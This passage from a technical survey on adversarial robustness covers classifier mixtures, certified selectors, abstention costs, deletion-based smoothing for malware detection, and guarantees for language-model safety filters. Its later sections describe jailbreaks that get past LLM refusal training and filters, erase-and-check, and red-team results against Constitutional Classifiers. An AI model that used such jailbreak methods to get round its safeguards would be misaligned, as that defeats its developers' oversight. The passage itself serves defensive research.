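This becomes a certificate only with a proven lower bound on h's lead under perturbation, which randomized smoothing can provide. In the earlier example with σ = 0.5, a label with 99% of the votes keeps at least 62.8% under a perturbation of length 1.0. With two labels, its lead is then at least 0.256, so a mixture with w = 0.8 keeps its label out to a radius of about 1.0, compared with 1.16 for h alone.

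The paper's own formula for smoothed networks gives a radius of only 0.41 in this case. The formula is valid but loose, because it applies the smoothing argument after scaling h's probabilities by w and giving the remaining 1 − w to the rival label. In one of the paper's experiments on CIFAR-10, an ordinary smoothed classifier with less noise certified more images than a mixture with the same clean accuracy. Bai and colleagues suggest this is because smoothed networks are often right but unconfident under large perturbations. That is plausible, but the loose formula probably contributed.

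The guarantee covers only images that h classifies correctly. Images that the mixture gets right only because of g therefore have no certificate, and the mixture's certified accuracy cannot exceed h's.

### Why confidence matters

The same limit, (1 − w)/w, determines how many of h's mistakes g can correct. If h is wrong on a clean image and g is certain of the correct label, the mixture is right when h's wrong label leads the correct one by less than the limit. Mixing therefore works well if h has large leads on attacked images it gets right and small leads on clean images it gets wrong.

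Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023) measured the average lead of the top label over the runner-up for two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*. They used 20-step PGD as the attack.

| Network | Clean, right | Clean, wrong | Attacked, right | Attacked, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.982 | 0.698 | 0.602 | 0.998 |
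| Robust | 0.854 | 0.434 | 0.768 | 0.635 |

The standard network is most confident when an attack has fooled it, so its confidence is no use for detecting attacks. The robust network, h, is more confident on attacked images it gets right than on clean images it gets wrong. The medians for these two groups, 0.933 and 0.378, are further apart than the averages. With w = 0.6, the limit is 0.67, which lies between the medians. More than half of the attacked images that h gets right are therefore above the limit, and more than half of its clean mistakes are below it and can be corrected if the correct label is h's second choice.

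In the experiments with fixed weights, the mixture's accuracy under PGD rose from near zero to more than 30% around w = 0.5, which is about two-thirds of h's accuracy under the same attack. Above that weight, clean accuracy declined only slowly.

### Adaptive smoothing and MixedNUTS

Adaptive smoothing sets w separately for each image. A small network, adapted from a detector of adversarial inputs, takes internal features of both classifiers as input and outputs w. Its training data include attacks designed to lower w.

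Bai and colleagues prove that some choice of w makes the mixture right whenever either network is right. But the proof sets w to 0 if g gives the true label and to 1 otherwise, so it relies on the label that the classifier is supposed to predict. The proof doesn't show that a network can learn to choose w this way.

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, use one w for all images and change the confidences instead. They give g's chosen label a probability of 1 and every other label 0. They then standardize h's scores, push low ones towards zero and raise the results to a power. This widens clear leads and shrinks narrow ones, almost always without changing h's label. To choose the settings, the program:

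1. collects clean images that h gets wrong and attacked images that it gets right
2. tries 512 versions of the transformation, and for each finds the limit that 98.5% of the leads on those attacked images exceed (99% for ImageNet)
3. keeps the version with the fewest clean mistakes above its limit
4. sets w to 1/(1 + limit).

The resulting weights on h are 0.999 for CIFAR-10, 0.986 for CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in a hundred classes) and 0.997 for ImageNet. Even a weight of 0.001 on g can change the predicted label, because the transformation leaves h's top labels almost tied on many doubtful images.

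The table shows clean accuracy, with accuracy under AutoAttack in brackets. The standard networks have 0% accuracy under attack. The mixture is more accurate overall than its robust network when the share of inputs that are attacked is below the value in the last column.

| Dataset and method | Standard network | Robust network | Mixture | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adaptive smoothing | 98.50% | 93.25% (70.69%) | 95.23% (68.06%) | 43% |
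| CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS | 98.50% | 93.27% (71.07%) | 95.19% (69.71%) | 59% |
| CIFAR-100, adaptive smoothing | 91.38% | 75.22% (42.67%) | 85.21% (38.72%) | 72% |
| CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS | 91.38% | 75.22% (42.67%) | 83.08% (41.80%) | 90% |
| ImageNet, MixedNUTS | 86.18% | 78.92% (59.56%) | 81.48% (58.50%) | 71% |

On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS gains 7.9 points of clean accuracy and loses 0.9 points of robust accuracy, a far better tradeoff than retraining with a different TRADES weight usually gives. But the mixtures in the table are still 3.3 to 8.3 points less accurate on clean images than their own standard networks. Both CIFAR-10 mixtures have higher clean accuracy than RobustBench's ordinary network (94.78%), so a developer could again claim no loss by choosing that network as the baseline.

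Running two networks also takes more computation. MixedNUTS needs about 25% more than its robust network alone on CIFAR-10 and twice as much on ImageNet.

These mixtures have no certificates because nobody has proved how large a lead their adversarially trained networks keep. Replacing g's probabilities with ones and zeros removes its gradients, so Bai and colleagues tested the mixtures by giving AutoAttack a differentiable substitute that also partly bypasses the transformation of h. Without the bypass, measured accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 42.97% instead of 41.80%, and the gradient-free Square Attack found 12 vulnerable images that the other attacks had missed. With the bypass, Square Attack found none, which makes gradient masking less likely.

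Mixture-of-experts networks learn during training how to combine their components. *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) identifies the individual experts as the most vulnerable parts and trains them to give similar outputs on clean and attacked inputs. *Divided We Fall* (2025) jointly trains the experts and the gate that weights them. It reports clean accuracy above 90% on both of its datasets, though somewhat below that of undefended networks.

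### The selector as a target

Like an estimator of the threat level, a selector that chooses between networks gives the adversary another target.

In one CIFAR-100 experiment with adaptive smoothing, the weighting network was trained on PGD attacks that could not use its gradients. The mixture's accuracy was 40.04% under such attacks, 30.59% when PGD could use those gradients, and 23.54% under AutoAttack. The robust network alone had 36.98% accuracy under AutoAttack, so adding a standard network and this weighting network lowered accuracy by about 13 points.

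Training the selector on stronger attacks raised the mixture's accuracy under AutoAttack to 32.94%. Its accuracy on clean images was 80.90%, compared with 69.17% for the robust network alone. This is much better, but it depends on the training attacks resembling the adversary's. *Playing it Safe* (2019) points out that many detectors of adversarial inputs had already failed against attacks that targeted the classifier and detector together.

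A minimum weight limits the damage an adversary can do by manipulating the selector. If the selector cannot output a w below 0.8, the mixture keeps its label wherever h's lead stays above 0.25, even if the adversary controls the selector completely. The minimum also limits how many of h's mistakes g can correct.

### Certified selectors

*Certify or Predict* (Müller, Balunovic and Vechev, 2021) proposed also certifying the selector, which sends each input either to a certified network or to a more accurate standard one. An input is certified only if the selector provably keeps sending it to the certified network and that network's label provably stays the same. The certified radius is the smaller of the selector's radius and the network's, as in dual smoothing's choice of a noise level.

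*Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) extended the design to randomized smoothing. Its selector chooses the smoothed network when the base network is fairly confident, meaning that the entropy of its output is below a threshold. Each of the two certificates gets half of the failure probability. If the selector's vote is too close, the system returns a label only if both networks predict it, and otherwise abstains.

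These are their ImageNet results at σ = 0.5, with a ResNet-50 as the smoothed network and an EfficientNet-B7 as the standard one:

| Entropy threshold | Clean accuracy | Certified at radius 0.5 | Certified at radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard network only) | 83.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 80.0% | 32.6% | 28.2% |
| 0.2 | 75.4% | 41.2% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 68.8% | 44.4% | 39.2% |
| 1.0 (smoothed network only) | 57.2% | 48.8% | 42.2% |

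At a threshold of 0.1, the system loses only 3.4 points of clean accuracy and certifies two-thirds as many images at radius 1.0 as the smoothed network alone. But the selector provably chose the smoothed network for only 45% of images. The other 55% have no certificate, and those sent to the standard network are as easy to attack as if the system had no defence. The system's high clean accuracy therefore comes partly from images without certified robustness.

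Better smoothing methods have since surpassed these figures. The denoising method of Carlini and colleagues had 77.1% clean accuracy and certified 54.3% of images at radius 1.0, without a standard network. The two methods could be combined by replacing the ResNet-50 here with a denoised classifier.

### Abstention as a hidden cost

Abstaining avoids relying on an undefended network, but some ordinary inputs then get no answer.

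Suppose a standard classifier labels 10,000 benign inputs with 95% accuracy, giving 9,500 right answers and 500 wrong ones. A robust system abstains on 1,000 of these inputs and is right on 95% of the rest:

| | Standard classifier | System that abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 9,500 | 8,550 |
| Wrong answers | 500 | 450 |
| No answer | 0 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy on answered inputs | 95% | 95% |
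| Right answers as a share of all inputs | 95% | 85.5% |

A report that gives only accuracy on answered inputs would show no loss, although the system leaves 10% of benign inputs unanswered and gives 950 fewer right answers and 50 fewer wrong ones. Abstaining is worthwhile here only if a wrong answer is more than 20 times as bad as a missing one. If the 1,000 abstentions had included all 500 errors, a wrong answer would only have to be more than twice as bad.

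The choice of which inputs to reject therefore matters a lot. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) argues for rejecting inputs that the classifier would get wrong, rather than every altered input. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks correctly classify more than half of adversarial inputs, so rejecting all of them would discard many correct answers. Better selection reduces the number of correct answers lost to abstention but may not eliminate the loss. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) studies a two-class problem and finds a trade-off between robustness and performance on unaltered inputs, no matter how the system chooses what to reject.

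Abstention can also make a defence look stronger than it is, since an attack could fail just because the classifier abstained. In its attack tests, *Robust Privacy* (2026) therefore requires the classifier to always return a label.

An adversary may want the system to abstain, for example to overload the people who review rejected inputs. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) uses a total robust loss that counts a loss if an allowed perturbation makes the system either mislabel the input or reject it. The penalty for a rejection can depend on how far the adversary moved the input, so a developer can penalize a system heavily for rejecting an input after a tiny change.

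## Guarantees for text, network traffic and language-model filters

For images, the size of a perturbation is a distance between two lists of numbers of equal length. Text and program files need another measure, because an adversary can change their length and can't change a word or byte by a small fraction. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) uses edit distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. A token may be a word or word piece in a text, or a byte in a file.

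Counting the positions where two sequences differ would work less well, because inserting one byte at the start of a file shifts every later byte. Almost every position may then change, even though the edit distance is only 1.

### Voting over random deletions

Randomized deletion (RS-Del) deletes tokens at random instead of adding Gaussian noise. It makes many copies of the input and keeps each token in a copy with probability q. A base classifier labels each copy, and RS-Del returns the majority label.

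Suppose the adversary replaces r given tokens, and apply the same random deletions to the original and the altered input. With probability (1 − q)^r, the deletions remove all r positions. The two copies are then identical and must get the same label. The votes can differ only in the remaining cases, so no label's share can change by more than

$$1-(1-q)^r$$

A label with a share p_A of the votes therefore keeps a share of at least p_A − 1 + (1 − q)^r, and it remains the majority label as long as this exceeds one half.

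If q = 0.5%, each copy keeps about one token in 200, and a label with 99% of the votes survives any 134 substitutions. It also survives 136 insertions, because a copy that loses all the inserted tokens is an ordinary random copy of the original. It survives 780 deletions, because r deletions can raise the share of votes for other labels from 1% to at most 1%/(1 − q)^r. This limit holds because random copies of the original that happen to lose the same r tokens are ordinary copies of the shortened input. Huang and colleagues prove that their bound is lowest when all r edits are substitutions, so that case covers any mixture of edits. They could not obtain a tight bound with the Neyman–Pearson argument used for Gaussian noise, so the true radius may be larger.

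The direction of the edit matters when a system certifies inputs as they arrive. Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that if the adversary inserts tokens, deleting them from the received text recovers the original, so the defender has to certify against deletions. In this example, that is easier by a factor of almost six. But the insertions may have lowered the vote share so far that the received text gets no certificate.

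### Malware detection with most of the file missing

Huang and colleagues tested the method on MalConv, a neural network that reads the raw bytes of a program and labels it malicious or benign. The last column gives the largest radius the formula allows, which occurs when every copy gets the same label.

| Dataset | Bytes deleted | Clean accuracy | Median certified radius (edits) | Largest possible radius |
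|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | none | 98.9% | | |
| | 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| | 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |
| VTFeed | none | 98.9% | | |
| | 97% | 92.1% | 22 | 22 |
| | 99% | 86.9% | 68 | 68 |

The median radii are almost at the maximum, so a larger radius requires deleting more of the file. At 99.5% deletion on Sleipnir2, certified accuracy at a radius of 128 bytes is 91%, and clean accuracy falls by only 2.4 points.

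Results are worse on VTFeed, a dataset of files that people submitted to the scanning service VirusTotal. Clean accuracy falls by 6.8 points at 97% deletion and by 12 points at 99%. Huang and colleagues write that the loss on this dataset is at most 7%, which contradicts the 12-point drop in their own table. The Sleipnir2 result may overstate the method's performance, since all the benign files in that dataset came from a single Windows 7 virtual machine and may differ from the malware in ways that are easy to detect.

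Whether 128 bytes is a lot depends on the attack. When Huang and colleagues ran a widely used set of hand-written detection rules on VTFeed files, 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes. But several published attacks change tens of kilobytes or even megabytes.

A malware detector can also use an uneven vote, because few people would try to make a harmless program look malicious. Huang and colleagues lowered the share of votes needed to flag a file, which raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes with the same accuracy. They retuned the base network to keep false alarms at 0.5%. For the 582-byte radius, the formula implies that about 5% of the votes must be enough to flag a file.

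Each certificate has a failure probability of 5%, much higher than the usual 0.1% for images. This seems unnecessary, because with the 4,000 certification copies that Huang and colleagues use, a unanimous vote at 99.5% deletion certifies 137 edits at either failure probability. The long computing time is harder to avoid. Certifying the 27,832 VTFeed test files took 500 hours, or about 65 seconds per file, while the undefended network needed four minutes for all of them. Huang and colleagues note that their program was not optimized.

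### Erase-and-check

A filter for a language model labels requests as harmful or harmless before the model answers. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) protects such a filter without random sampling. The adversary starts from a harmful prompt and may add up to d tokens, but may not change or remove the original ones.

The method, erase-and-check, deletes up to d tokens from the received prompt in every way that could undo an allowed addition. It runs the filter on the full prompt and every shortened version, and flags the prompt if the filter flags any of them. One of these versions is the original prompt, before any addition. If the filter recognizes the original as harmful, erase-and-check will also flag it with any allowed addition.

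The certified accuracy on harmful prompts is therefore at least the filter's ordinary accuracy on them, whatever the value of d. It was 92% on 520 prompts with the language model Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 prompts with DistilBERT, a small text classifier trained for the task. But a filter that flagged every prompt would also score 100%, so these figures mean little without the accuracy on harmless prompts.

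Harmless prompts are where the cost appears, because every shortened version is another chance for a false alarm. The number of versions depends on where the adversary may add tokens. For a received prompt of 20 tokens and d = 6, there are:

- 7 versions if additions can come only at the end
- 106 if they form one block anywhere in the prompt
- 60,460 if they can be scattered.

Kumar and colleagues limited false alarms by also training DistilBERT on shortened harmless prompts. When guarding against one block of up to 30 tokens, it accepted 98.3% of harmless prompts and took 0.3 seconds per prompt. When guarding against six scattered tokens, it accepted 99.2% but took 28 seconds. Llama 2, which had no such training, lost accuracy quickly as the block grew, and they tested it only on blocks of up to 12 tokens.

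The 98.3% reflects two errors in 120 prompts, so the true false-alarm rate could be almost 6%. ChatGPT wrote the harmless prompts, which may make them easier to classify than what real users type.

A faster version checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts. It caught more than 90% of the prompts from one automated attack that added tokens at the end. But the random sample includes the original prompt, without the added tokens, only 30% of the time, so this version can guarantee at most a 30% chance of detection per attempt.

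### Noise only in the fields an attacker controls

Network traffic is closer to images. An intrusion detector often works on flows, which are records of single connections with a fixed list of fields. The attacker controls only some of these fields, so Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, adds Gaussian noise only to those. The noisy fields include ports, packet counts and sizes, TCP flags (yes-or-no signals that manage a connection) and, in two of the three datasets, the delays between the attacker's own packets. Whole-connection statistics and the other side's responses get no noise. The smoothing theorem then covers any change to the noisy fields within the certified ℓ2 radius, as long as the other fields stay fixed.

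This proviso is a weak point because an attacker who sends larger packets may also change statistics for the whole connection, which Li classifies as only indirectly controllable.

The radii are also too small to cover some changes an attacker can make. Flipping a flag from 0 to 1 is a change of length 1, but with σ = 0.25 and 200 noisy copies, no certified radius can exceed 0.456. These certificates therefore don't cover an attacker who flips a single flag, even though flags are listed as controllable.

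Li fine-tuned two language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B, to read the fields as text and name the type of traffic. The table gives their certified accuracy at σ = 0.25 against an attacker who can change every controllable field by up to 0.05. A certificate covers this attacker if its ℓ2 radius is at least 0.05√k, where k is the number of controllable fields.

| Dataset | Controllable fields | Radius needed | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
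|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 14 of 25 | 0.187 | 69.4% | 55.0% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 25 of 82 | 0.250 | 65.0% | 100.0% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 27 of 83 | 0.260 | 65.5% | 64.9% |

The RT-IoT2022 figures required four noisy copies of each training example. With two copies, as used for the other datasets, the figures were 3.0% and 3.6%.

Training on noise matters more than the choice of fields. On CIC-IDS-2018, models trained without noise had a certified accuracy of 21% and 14% at a radius of 0.05, no better than guessing at random among four classes. Training with noise raised this to 76% and 68%. The smoothed models classified 82% and 79% of unaltered flows correctly, compared with about 84% for an ordinary model. The test set had only 160 flows, so this loss may be due to chance.

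Li reports that adding noise only to the controllable fields leads adding it to every field by up to 72 points, in a comparison that used a model trained on noise in the controllable fields only. Against models trained on noise in every field, Li's method led on CIC-IDS-2018 by 19 points with LLaMA3 and 4 with Qwen3, but trailed by 17 points with LLaMA3 on HIKARI-2021. In another test, the controllable fields gave 70% certified accuracy, while random sets of the same number of fields averaged 72%. The better argument for Li's choice is that the certificate covers the fields an attacker can set.

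Li also attacked the smoothed models with perturbations designed to fool a different classifier. When each field could change by at most 0.05, the models resisted the attack on 91.4% of CIC-IDS-2018 flows and 98.4% of HIKARI-2021 flows. These figures are not comparable with the certified accuracies listed beside them, 67.5% and 81.7%. The attack results include only flows that the model classified correctly before the attack, while certified accuracy includes all flows and counts errors and abstentions as failures. The 0.05 limit also applies to each field separately in the attack, but to the total ℓ2 length of the perturbation in the certificate.

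The attack results can be converted approximately to accuracies over all flows by multiplying them by the smoothed models' accuracies on unaltered flows. For the two models with certified figures, these were 79% (Qwen3 on CIC-IDS-2018) and 88% (LLaMA3 on HIKARI-2021), so the accuracies under attack are about 72% and 87%. The certified accuracies against the same attacker, from the table above, are 55% and 65%. Worst-case accuracy is therefore roughly between 55% and 72% for Qwen3 and between 65% and 87% for LLaMA3. Attacks designed for the smoothed models might lower the upper figures considerably.

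### Filters on requests and answers

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but some prompts, known as jailbreaks, get past this training. A universal jailbreak works for most questions in a domain, such as chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a defence with two filters, one for the request and one for the answer. The researchers wrote rules for permitted and forbidden content, had language models generate training examples from these rules, and trained the filters on the examples. The answer filter checks the answer again with each new token and can stop it midway.

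In automated tests on jailbreak attempts held back from training, the system's refusal rate rose from 14% to over 95%. Some of the answers it still gave may have been harmless. Refusals on Anthropic's real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computation required rose by 23.7%.

The same paper reports that people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to find a universal jailbreak, and none succeeded. But they were attacking an earlier prototype that refused far more requests, so the paper doesn't show that one system achieved both this resistance to human attacks and the later system's low refusal rate.

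*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Anthropic, reduces both drawbacks. It replaces the two filters with one that evaluates the answer together with the request. To save computation, a lightweight first stage screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger second stage. In the final version, the first stage is a weighted sum of the language model's internal activations, which adds almost no computation. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial where its outputs did not affect users. It needs about a fortieth of the computation of the single combined filter.

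When harmful requests are rare, even a low false-refusal rate can make most refusals wrong. Suppose a filter receives a million harmless requests and 100 harmful ones, and stops 95 of the harmful ones. At a false-refusal rate of 0.4%, it also refuses 4,000 harmless requests, so only 2.3% of all refusals are correct. At a rate of 0.05%, it refuses 500 harmless requests, and 16% of all refusals are correct. Anthropic's published rates describe all traffic, including any harmful requests, so the rates for harmless requests alone may be slightly lower.

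Cunningham and colleagues compare their systems by how often paid testers found a serious vulnerability. They define this as an attack that gets the system to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Vulnerabilities found | Queries by testers | Vulnerabilities per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer filters | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
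| One combined filter | 2 | 226,000 | 8.85 |
| Two-stage filter | 5 | 569,000 | 8.78 |

The combined filter's rate is less than half that of the separate filters, but that rate is based on only two events. If both systems were equally vulnerable and discoveries were independent, a result at least this favourable to the combined filter would still occur about a quarter of the time.

In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack on the final system got answers to all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model gives. The paid testers had also found no such attack on the two-stage filter, but experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

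### No agreed radius for rewording

Like robust accuracy for images, these results measure only the attacks that people tried. A guarantee would need a perturbation set, and counting edits is a poor way to define a set of texts with the same meaning. Huang and colleagues note that changing "likes" to "hates" takes only one word replacement. A small edit radius can therefore contain both harmful and harmless requests, while a complete rewording of a harmful request lies outside it. Developers have no agreed radius that contains all the rewordings and nothing else.

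Erase-and-check could still certify a filter against added tokens, but requests to deployed systems can be long. For a request of 1,000 tokens and one added block of up to 20, the filter would have to check 19,811 versions. If each version of a harmless request had an independent 0.05% chance of being wrongly flagged, the filter would refuse almost every harmless request. Because the versions are so similar, its errors would overlap heavily and it would refuse fewer, but it would still have to check all 19,811 versions.

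The proxy certificate that Zargarbashi and colleagues proposed in 2026 requires much less computation. They suggest it for language models and mention token insertions and deletions as possible perturbation sets.

But the proxy limits only the average rate of false approvals, usually to 5%, which is a poor fit for a filter. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, the proxy could approve altered versions of all 100 and raise the average by only 0.01 percentage points.
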